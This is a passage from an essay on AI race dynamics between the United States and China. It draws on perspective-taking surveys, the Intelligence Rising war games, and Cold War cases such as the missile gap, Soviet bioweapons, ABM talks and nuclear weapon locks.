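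AI may well shift the balance of power, and each government worries about what the other will be able to do in a few years. Knowing how carefully the other side tests its models today would not remove that worry. But the players in Quek's experiment were in a contest of force and had no shared danger that both could reduce by slowing down.

### Imagining the other side

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Quek ran matching survey experiments with members of the public in the United States and China for *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). They tested whether ordinary people reason in a way that contributes to the security dilemma, without seeing how their own country's moves look to the other side. They also prompted respondents to consider the other country's point of view, which psychologists call perspective-taking, and measured how this changed the policies respondents favoured.

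Both publics showed the pattern, Chinese respondents more strongly. Perspective-taking significantly changed what people wanted their government to do, but it often pushed them towards escalation. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek conclude that scholars had overstated the calming effect of empathy.

The direction of the effect depended on what respondents already believed. People who think the other side is acting out of fear can become calmer when they take its perspective. The exercise can backfire among those who see a threat to their own country's identity or goals. For example, an American who is convinced that China wants to drive the United States out of Asia will probably imagine planning to do that when they put themselves in Beijing's position.

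*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reuses data from American and Chinese surveys and experiments and reports that perspective-taking lowers support for escalation. If this holds up, the average effect may depend on how the analyst handles the data. For now, the published result deserves more weight because the 2025 paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried to reduce the sense of threat more directly. In parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023, they prompted respondents to think about one of several things that theorists expect to soften the security dilemma, including the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and the way each side's fear feeds the other's. None of the prompts easily lowered people's perception of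 threat. The prompt about mutual fear is the closest to Thorbecke's picture of two sides racing in the dark, and its result suggests that merely telling people about this cycle does little to make them feel less threatened.

Perspective-taking did somewhat better when the subject was cooperation on a common problem. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* covers 6,292 respondents in three rounds of an American survey. The survey asked some of them to take the perspective of China's or India's leader, and asked all of them whether the United States should accept treaty limits on carbon emissions or tactical nuclear weapons. Perspective-taking raised support for the limits modestly, and only among people with weak attachments to a party. American officials who decide on AI policy seldom have weak party attachments, so the finding is less hopeful than it first seems.

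In all these surveys, respondents had to imagine the other side's view. Abbe (2026), writing for the US Army War College, warns American officials about mirror imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival judges and decides as they would. Taking the rival's perspective doesn't cure this habit, because people can try hard to imagine another mind and still get it wrong. Under Sheehan's proposal, a Chinese official would instead describe what Beijing fears, and the Americans could question the description. The surveys are therefore good evidence against relying on empathy, but weaker evidence against asking the other side what it fears.

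Lin and Ralston (2026), in *The Elusive Consensus*, come closer to testing what happens when the other side speaks. In December 2022 they surveyed 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 foreign policy experts, including 255 who had held policy posts under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump. Every respondent read that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had called concerns about Chinese infrastructure projects in Africa overstated. Some also read one of three reasons: that China was forgiving and restructuring debts, that everyone could gain from the projects, or that the United States invested in Africa in the same way.

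Lin and Ralston found only weak evidence that Americans share a view of how threatening China is or how to interpret its reassurances. The same Chinese statement about AI might therefore persuade one part of the government and irritate another. Researchers studying how Washington would respond to better information need to consider who there would receive it.

### What players do in simulated races

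The surveys did not concern AI. The richest record on AI comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race between governments and companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams negotiate with each other. Each team also chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either its policy or its research secret. The facilitator then works out what happens. Research leads step by step to "radically transformative AI", meaning systems that change society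 about as much as farming or the steam engine did, and dice help decide whether such a system is safe.

When the teams made all their research public, the companies almost always began to race. Secrecy also caused problems, since teams spied on one another in most games and a hidden project's success often depended on fending off hackers. In quite a few games, the side that was behind discovered that its rival was close to the final system and attacked to stop it. *The Manhattan Trap* cites another war game with the same pattern. Armstrong's model had already suggested that close races are dangerous when everyone can see them, but its teams could only cut safety, while the players in these games could also use cyberattacks and military force.

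Players talked a lot, often insincerely. Companies spent much of their time persuading both governments that safety mattered, but gave it little priority in their own research. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the final system jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Stronger verification made cheating harder, but players rarely prioritized audits. Agreements that teams drafted hastily near the end also tended to collapse.

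In almost every game, the facilitator offered teams the choice of waiting because of safety concerns before they deployed the final system. No team ever waited, even though many of the players knew the dangers well. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and five other games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members work on AI risk.

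The rules may be part of the explanation. Each team had conditions for victory, and the game was about to end, so a team that waited had no later turns in which to benefit. Players also risked only a disappointing end to a game, and people might be much more careful when the catastrophe would be real.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Their evidence comes from the memories of the three facilitators, who also designed the game, judged the players' moves and helped write the paper. The facilitators filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. No control group played with the teams' progress hidden or without negotiations, so it is unclear how much of the racing came from openness and how much from the game's rules.

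The facilitators also report that players in the role of China acted more consistently than the American side to reduce the gravest risks. But twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight entirely online and none in China, so this result probably reflects how Western players imagine Beijing more than how Beijing would act. Still, after the games the facilitators thought that the best outcomes needed early recognition of the danger, years of building trust and eventually agreements with strict verification. Sheehan's regular talks would provide the early start, but he hopes to do without the trust and the agreements.

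### Would leaders behave differently?

Few of the participants in these studies had experience in government, but that may matter less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which political elites and members of the public had received the same treatment, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups. Many of the differences in attitude that do exist come from elites' age, education and other demographic traits more than from their expertise.

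Leaders also decide with advisers, and committees may be harder to reassure than individuals. In a large experiment by Kertzer and three co-authors on how people judge an adversary's resolve, groups began with higher estimates than individuals did and changed them less when new information arrived. If groups judge a rival's caution in the same way, a delegation could return from Beijing convinced that Chinese officials take a danger seriously, but the committee that hears its report could still keep its first impression.

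The experiments' small payments and short sessions are harder to correct for. A player who trusts the wrong partner loses a little money, whereas a president could lose a war or an election, so talk should be less persuasive between governments. But governments can meet for years and compare what the other side said with what it did, which most participants had no chance to do.

### Fears and capabilities

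In Bornstein and Gilula's assurance game, the groups needed to hear that the other side would also rather stay out of the fight, not to learn how strong it was. The Intelligence Rising games suggest that news of a rival's progress can instead set off a race or an attack. Though the missing control groups weaken this evidence, it favours Sheehan's choice of subject over former American officials' hope that talks would reveal China's advances.

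What the rival fears also matters. When Americans and Chinese imagine each other's fears in a military dispute, they see that the other side regards them as the threat, and many resent it. But a Chinese official who describes the danger of an AI system escaping its operators isn't accusing anyone. This is more like the question about carbon emissions, where taking China's view slightly raised support for an agreement. Fear of the technology alone did not restrain the players of Intelligence Rising, though, and they may have needed to believe that the other teams were frightened enough to stop as well.

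None of these experiments isolates that belief. A researcher could do so by having two teams race over many rounds and decide in each how much to spend on safety. Each team would learn how likely its rival thinks a disaster is, how far the rival has got, both, or neither. If Sheehan and Thorbecke are right, teams that had underestimated their rival's concern should spend more on safety once they learn of it. If the game is chicken instead, they should spend less.

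## Cold War cases of misjudged rivals

During the Cold War, governments raced against rivals they had badly misjudged, and their archives now show much of what they believed. If Sheehan and Thorbecke are right, a false belief should have driven each build-up, and correcting the belief should have stopped or at least slowed it. But a false belief could have driven a build-up even if correcting it made no difference, because a government can find other reasons to continue a programme it began out of fear.

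Historians have closely studied the American belief in a "missile gap", the Allied fear of a German atomic bomb (which predates the Cold War) and the Soviet biological weapons programme after 1972. The first two cases concern a rival's capabilities. The third is closer to Sheehan's subject, because Soviet officials apparently misjudged whether the other side was holding back.

### From bombers to missiles

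The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake. On 13 July 1955, American air attachés in Moscow saw 28 Bison bombers fly past at an air show. US Air Force analysts assumed the Soviet Union had about twice as many, and a year later the official forecast was that within four or five years it could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells the story in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). Bird and Bird reprint his chapter in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, alongside an internal history by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

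CIA economists used serial numbers to undermine the forecast. The Air Force thought the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. But the tail numbers in photographs ran from 10 to 14, then from 20 to 24, with none ending in 5 to 9, so a batch was probably only five. The Air Force stood by its figure, partly because it assumed that Moscow wanted to attack a long list of American targets and would need about 500 bombers to do it.

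In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, weeks after its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The agencies dropped the bomber forecast, and in November they predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan argues that Air Force analysts had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. Even the economists who had been right about the Bison accepted the new forecast. They had corrected the bomber estimate but still shared the belief behind it, that the Soviet Union meant to attack.

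### The forecasts and the count

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim, although by August 1958 they had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, too few for a country about to deploy hundreds. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, concluded instead that the CIA must have missed some tests, and he persuaded Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions. A committee looked for the missing tests and found none.

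The table compares the forecasts the agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers in the CIA's later analysis, as Bird and Bird reproduce them.

| | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast of most agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Middle of 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Middle of 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Middle of 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

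By August 1960 the agencies disagreed even more. For mid-1963 the Air Force expected 700 Soviet missiles, the CIA 400, and the Army and Navy 200. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for money. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, nonetheless insisted in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had acted in good faith. Even honest analysts may lean towards what suits their service when the evidence is thin.

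President Dwight Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what became of the bomber gap, and the answer made him sceptical of the missile gap. He also had photographs from secret U-2 spy plane flights. The public did not know his reasons, and Democrats who had heard mainly the Air Force's numbers accused him of neglecting the country's defences.

Satellite photographs settled most of the argument over the missile gap. In August 1960, one Corona satellite mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Later missions showed that suspected launch sites were empty or barely begun. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. The first Soviet ICBM had proved too cumbersome for wide deployment, and Moscow was waiting for a better one.

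In September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The text, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that contains the eventual figure of 91. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and kept to about 50 launchers for mid-1961. The fuller version in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) lists his reasons, including that Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" pointed to a substantial missile force. Photographs that showed no launchers could not easily change a judgment based partly on Soviet behaviour.

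### Why the United States built a thousand Minutemen

The false belief drove part of the build-up. After Sputnik, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In his first months as president, he tripled the rate of building Polaris missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM that could be kept in an underground silo.

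By then, Kennedy's officials were coming to doubt the missile gap. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that they had concluded by February or March 1961 that the United States was ahead. Kennedy sent Congress his enlarged missile programme in late March. Belief in a Soviet lead had shaped his campaign promises, but it explains less of what he did in office.

Correcting the belief did not stop the US missile programme. Shortly after the September estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended having 900 Minuteman missiles in silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967. It put current Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers, somewhat above the new estimate, and described the Soviet build-up as "deliberately paced, not a crash program".

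His reasons again rested on a new forecast that replaced a discredited one. He wrote that the number of Soviet missiles in the mid-1960s was uncertain because it depended on decisions that Moscow might not yet have made and that American decisions would influence. A new Minuteman would take about 26 months from order to readiness. He also wanted to be able to destroy both Soviet forces and Soviet cities after absorbing an attack. The cities required only 200 aiming points, but his list for 1967 included 400 to 1,100 Soviet missiles in hardened silos. He acknowledged that there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening its missiles at all.

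McNamara understood the security dilemma. He rejected a force big enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because Moscow would find it intolerable and might respond with an arms race. Yet he expected that, if the most likely estimates were right, his own proposal would give the United States substantial superiority even after a Soviet attack. A Soviet planner counting missiles would have had trouble telling the force he proposed from the one he rejected.

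Domestic politics pushed in the same direction. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos and 300 mobile ones by 1967, and the head of its Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 in all. Many members of Congress also favoured a big force. One Pentagon adviser later said that a thousand was chosen because it was a round number. Desmond Ball, in *Politics and Force Levels* (University of California Press), attributes the size of the force largely to bargaining within the government. Scholars who take McNamara's memorandum at face value see it as a sensible hedge. The documents cannot fully settle this, since an official who had accepted a political compromise would still have written a strategic justification for it.

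In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) confirmed that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". He conceded that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Moscow's planned forces. He also described an arms race as a cycle of action and reaction, and warned of a "mad momentum" behind new nuclear weapons (both passages reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

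His concession is some of the best historical support for visibility, but it concerns information about plans, which satellites cannot photograph. Soviet officials might have described their plans in regular talks, though after years of Khrushchev's boasts the Americans would have had little reason to believe them. Where Moscow had not yet decided on a number, even an honest official could not have given one.

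### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

By the autumn of 1961 the Americans knew that Khrushchev had been bluffing, and they chose to say so. On 21 October Gilpatric told a meeting of business leaders that, even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Kennedy and the State Department had approved the text, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*. Gilpatric later said in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that one purpose of the speech was to influence Moscow during the crisis over access to Berlin, and that the other concerned discussions with NATO allies.

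In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. The plan included 40 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles. By the CIA's later count, the Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers, so the deployment would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missile launchers that could reach the United States.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argue in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that American displays of superiority, including Gilpatric's speech, helped provoke the deployment. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), also describe Khrushchev's concern about the missile balance, but they give more weight to his fear of losing Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961. Khrushchev's memoirs mention both motives, but he was writing after the crisis had gone badly and had reason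 to stress the defence of a small ally.

Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, so his bluff could no longer substitute for real missiles. That gave him one more reason to look for a cheap way to catch up, although he made his decision seven months later, after several other provocations. The speech probably contributed, but it is unlikely to have been enough by itself.

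Better information can also tempt the stronger side to strike first. The American Prospect (1994) published notes of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961 and interpreted them as a briefing on plans for an American surprise attack. On this reading, some Air Force and CIA leaders expected the United States to have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike in late 1963. The interpretation is open to dispute, because the committee that prepared the briefing normally studied Soviet attacks on the United States. Still, Soviet leaders had reason to worry about what the United States might do with an accurate count of their missiles.

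### The German bomb

Fear of Germany started the American atomic project. German chemists had split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. Germany also had first-rate physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and access to Czech uranium. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mostly by the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

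The American fear that Germany would get the atomic bomb first was reasonable initially but later became false. By mid-1942 German officials had judged that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept their work small. That same year the Americans began to expand their own work into the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944.

The US Army's Alsos mission followed the advancing troops into Europe to find out how far Germany had got in building an atomic bomb. In late November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, went through papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg. They showed that Germany had no bomb and not even a working reactor. In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalls telling an army officer that the Americans would now not have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if they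 had such a weapon, they would use it.

Work at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he is usually described as the only scientist to leave for that reason. In his essay "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), he writes that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, others because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared that leaving would hurt their careers.

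The US government's aims had changed before the discovery in Strasbourg. In September 1944 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Historians still disagree about the main motive by 1945. Many emphasise the wish to end the war quickly, and Barton Bernstein adds that officials had long assumed they would use the weapon. Gar Alperovitz, in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), stresses the wish to impress the Soviet Union. Any of these motives could have persisted after officials learned that Germany had no bomb.

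It is also a weak test of correction, because the news came late. Germany was close to defeat, and the Americans had already built most of their factories and would test a bomb within eight months. If Roosevelt had received the same news in early 1942, before the expensive decisions, he might have put the money into other weapons.

The Germans made the opposite mistake and assumed that they were ahead. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, where hidden microphones recorded their disbelief at the news of Hiroshima. Historians disagree on why the German effort stayed small. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), suggests that Heisenberg held it back on purpose, while Mark Walker emphasises the official judgement that a bomb could not be ready in time. On Walker's account, learning of the American programme might have changed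 that judgement and set off the race that the Allies already thought they were in. Ignorance seems to have kept one side calm, as in the South African case that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

### Soviet biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons but does not provide for inspections. By 1974 the Soviet Union had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly worked on biological weapons. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

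Ken Alibek was Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he writes that he and his colleagues did not believe the United States had given up biological weapons and thought they were keeping up with a secret American programme. Other participants have given similar accounts. Many of the staff probably did believe this, but the belief also made their work easier to excuse afterwards. Much less is public about what persuaded the Soviet leadership.

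American deception may have encouraged the belief. David Wise describes in *Cassidy's Run* (2000) how the FBI used a double agent, an army sergeant named Joseph Cassidy, to pass false information about nerve gas to Soviet intelligence. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff argued the same year that another deception had led Moscow to think the United States was secretly keeping a biological programme. If he is right, American agencies helped create the suspicion that American diplomats later tried to remove. However, there is no proof that the false reports reached Soviet leaders and influenced their decision.

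The Soviet leadership also had reasons for the programme that did not depend on believing the Americans were cheating. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist in the Soviet Academy of Sciences, promoted genetic engineering as a source of new weapons, which also brought money to a field in which Soviet science had fallen behind. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), treat such lobbying as an important part of the programme's history. If they are right, correcting the false belief in 1973 might have removed a justification for the programme but left its sponsors in place.

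One episode bears on Sheehan's expectation that governments will guard against dangers that threaten them at home. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued its weapons programme. Officials plainly understood the danger, but they seem to have thought the weapon was worth the risk.

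Visits came late and changed some minds. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the work. American and British experts inspected four Soviet sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team that included Alibek toured American sites that December. Alibek saw abandoned buildings and civilian research, and concluded that the American programme had ended. His visit had no effect on the institution he worked for, which needed to believe that the programme continued. According to his memoir, his superiors still wanted a report that found evidence of one.

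Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the treaty, and in September of that year Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. This trilateral process covered civilian plants in 1993 and 1994. According to David Kelly, a British inspector who took part, it ran into trouble when the Russian side claimed to see signs of weapons work at an American drug factory that the US Army had built for biological weapons in the Second World War. The Russian side also resisted visits to its own military laboratories and asked for access to American military facilities abroad. The process had stopped by about 1996.

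The problem was partly technical, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Visitors who suspected cheating could therefore find equipment to support their suspicion. Inspectors who count missiles have an easier task. The Russian military also had something to hide, and its refusals made the Americans and British more suspicious. In the 2020s, the American government was still accusing Russia of having an offensive biological programme.

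### Intelligence, dialogue and famous mistakes

Spying, captured papers and defectors did more than dialogue to correct these beliefs. Corona satellite photographs disproved the missile forecasts, the Strasbourg papers showed that Germany had no atomic bomb, and Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat before any diplomats visited it. But the comparison is unfair to dialogue, because the United States and the Soviet Union hardly discussed missile numbers in the 1950s and the Allies could not ask Germany about its nuclear research. The cases show that governments can learn a great deal without talks, but they offer little evidence of what earnest talks would have achieved. Alibek's tour, the closest case to a direct test, convinced him but not his superiors.

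The programmes also continued after the fears that started them had faded, because they had gained new purposes and people with a stake in the work. That weakens the hope that a reassured government will slow down, but judging reassurance only by whether programmes stopped is too strict. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen and got 1,000, and McNamara saved about $10 billion over five years by refusing the services' requests. He would have found it much harder to refuse if the estimate had been several hundred Soviet missiles. Correcting the estimate may have prevented a second build-up.

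Underestimates were also common, though historians tend to remember overestimates because an arsenal built to match an imaginary threat makes a good story. The CIA did not expect a Soviet atomic bomb before the early 1950s, but Moscow tested one in August 1949. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that American forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low for much of the 1960s. Western governments badly underestimated Biopreparat until Pasechnik defected. In each case an accurate picture would have been more alarming than the mistaken one, and more visibility might well have sped up the race.

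A fair sample would also include rivals who judged each other correctly and raced anyway, and programmes that governments dropped once a fear had passed, but few books cover either kind. The American nuclear-powered bomber may be an example of the second. In December 1958 a trade magazine reported that the Soviet Union was already flying such an aircraft, and supporters of the American project used the story to demand more money. The report was false, Eisenhower did not believe it, and Kennedy cancelled the project in March 1961. However, the project had also cost about a billion dollars without producing an aircraft, so the correction of the false report may not be why it was cancelled.

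## Cold War talks that shared fears and safety methods

In the 1960s Americans began telling the Soviet Union which nuclear dangers worried them and, in a few cases, how they guarded against them. They argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, and they described coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These are the closest precedents for a government telling a rival what it fears.

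### Why Americans feared missile defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to destroy incoming nuclear warheads. The US Army's first, Nike Zeus, hit its targets in tests over the Pacific, but Jack Ruina, who ran the Pentagon's research agency, told Kennedy in November 1961 that it would be of little use in a war. He explained why in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986). A good decoy weighed only a pound or two, so the Soviet Union could cheaply surround each warhead with dozens of them, and the defence would have minutes to tell the warhead from the decoys.

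A defence against nuclear attack also had to be almost perfect. In the Battle of Britain, shooting down about a tenth of the German bombers on each raid was enough, because few aircraft survived enough raids to do much damage. But if a hundred bombers each carry a one-megaton bomb, a defence that stops 99 of them still fails to save the city.

Even a poor missile defence can alarm a rival who isn't sure how poor it is. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, describes the two dangers that American scientists saw in such defences. The cheapest answer to a defence is more warheads, so defences would intensify the arms race. They would also make a crisis more dangerous by giving each side a reason to strike first, because a defence copes better with the few missiles that survive a first strike than with a full attack.

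By late 1966 the Americans had to decide whether to build their own missile defence system. *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a Department of Defense draft memorandum from McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson, cited three reasons. The Soviet Union was deploying missiles faster than forecast, it was building a defence around Moscow, and China had tested a missile with a nuclear warhead. McNamara later wrote in *Long Road to Reykjavik* that his department had assumed the Moscow system would spread across the Soviet Union, an assumption he called reasonable but perhaps incorrect.

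### Kosygin hears the argument

In London in February 1967, British ministers put the American case against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American diplomat's notes on the British record. Kosygin said he "fully understood" the view that one side's defences stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons, but he rejected the conclusion, arguing that nuclear war would be neutralised if every country perfected its defences. He called the American preference for offensive weapons a philosophy of "killing people in the cheapest possible way" and predicted that any money saved on defences would go into missiles. He also said that Moscow had taken no final decision, and remarked more than once that ABM systems were very expensive.

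Johnson and McNamara met Kosygin that June in Glassboro, New Jersey. Read's *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* records that McNamara used lunch on the 23rd to urge limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension, and criticised limiting only defences. Johnson told Kosygin that afternoon that he had misunderstood. Two days later Kosygin said he saw little chance of progress on disarmament while the war in Vietnam continued and the Middle East remained unsettled. A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him as "bemused" by McNamara's talk.

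More conversation might have cleared up the misunderstanding about offensive weapons. But Kosygin already understood the American fear, and had restated it accurately four months earlier. He believed that Moscow was doing more work on defences than Washington, and the United States still had more missiles that could reach the other side. To him, the Americans were asking the Soviet Union to stop in the one area where it was ahead. Chinese commentators now have a similar suspicion about American AI safety proposals.

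The State Department official who forwarded the British record of the talks to the White House called it the best insight so far into how Soviet leaders saw the issue. Sheehan hopes for roughly this kind of insight, although what Washington learned was that the Soviet premier disagreed.

The United States then weakened its own argument. At Glassboro, Johnson told Kosygin that he had held back full development of an ABM system to leave time for talks. Because he was under pressure from Congress, this restraint was some evidence that he was sincere. But in September McNamara announced that the United States would build a limited system against Chinese missiles, in the same speech in which he warned of the arms race's "mad momentum". A Soviet listener could reasonably have wondered whether the Americans believed their own argument.

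### The scientists' channel

Scientists had been making that case to each other for several years. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both blocs when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. They were Track II meetings, though the Soviet government chose its delegates, watched them closely and hoped to use them for propaganda.

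In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument against missile defence. He was more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings, and two Americans who knew him credited those meetings with the change. Rani finds this part of the story well supported. The conferences had created the connections that made the informal meetings possible, and the meetings gave the Americans enough contact to persuade their Soviet colleagues. Soviet scientists could read the American debate in journals, but that debate was about what was good for the United States. In person, the Americans could explain why limits would also be good for the Soviet Union and answer objections over several meetings.

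Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, names two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who then helped persuade their government. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed official arms talks until November 1969. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two missile-defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and banned nationwide defences. In 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

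### Did argument or cost change Moscow's mind?

Emanuel Adler, a political scientist, argued in 1992 that American strategists developed a shared theory of arms control as a way for nuclear rivals to avoid war, persuaded their own government of it, and then passed it on to their Soviet counterparts. *Unarmed forces* (Evangelista, 1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to trace how these ideas influenced the Soviet side. Evangelista argues that Soviet leaders were still fairly optimistic about missile defence in the late 1960s, so they would not have given it up without the scientists' argument against it.

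The other explanation is that Soviet leaders had practical reasons to accept a limit on ABMs, whether or not they had changed their minds about strategy. The Soviet system around Moscow was expensive and performed badly, and the Soviet Union built only about half of the launchers it had planned. The Americans had better radars and computers, and if they built a large system, Moscow would have had to match or overwhelm it. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze* (1987), Nitze, a member of the American negotiating team, recalls that he helped form a committee in spring 1969 to defend the ABM programme in the Senate. The programme survived, so the Soviet negotiators faced a country that was building a system. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Kosygin also wanted an arms agreement with Washington for its own sake, and a limit on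 a weapon that hardly worked was easy to accept.

The archives don't settle the matter. There is good evidence that scientists had access to Soviet leaders, but very little about what the scientists told them. Political leaders noticed when two Soviet delegates disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference, and officials sat in on a smaller Soviet–American meeting that December. Soviet negotiators later used the American argument about stability, but they may have done so only to please the Americans. Notes of a conversation, published as Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994), record that Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. Interviews fill some of the gap, but scientists who spent years at such meetings have reason to remember them as important.

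Kosygin's remarks in London are some of the best direct evidence, and they don't fit the persuasion account well. In February 1967 he already knew the argument and was unconvinced, but he volunteered that the systems were costly. The argument changed little between then and the treaty, while the United States decided to build missile defences and the Soviet programme ran into trouble. Technology and cost therefore better explain when Moscow moved. They explain less well why Soviet leaders accepted a near-ban on defences before securing comparable limits on offensive weapons, which they had insisted at Glassboro were the real problem. Years of discussion with Americans may have contributed to that decision.

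Rani thinks it about equally likely that the scientists' influence was crucial and that leaders would have agreed without it, yet still treats Pugwash as a big win for unofficial diplomacy. That seems generous given those even odds. It is probably fairer to say that, because of Pugwash, a proposal was ready and people in Moscow understood it when leaders found their own reasons to want one.

The treaty also did little to slow the race directly. Neither country had firm plans for a system that could stop a full attack, and the Soviet stock of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. Its larger effect was to make later negotiations easier. The two governments did not both have to accept the theory behind the treaty. Political scientists such as Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that many American officials never accepted mutual vulnerability and kept looking for an advantage.

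### Locks for nuclear weapons

Permissive action links (PALs) are coded locks that prevent a crew without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. The United States developed PALs out of fear about its own arsenal. In December 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft, with very few American soldiers guarding them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

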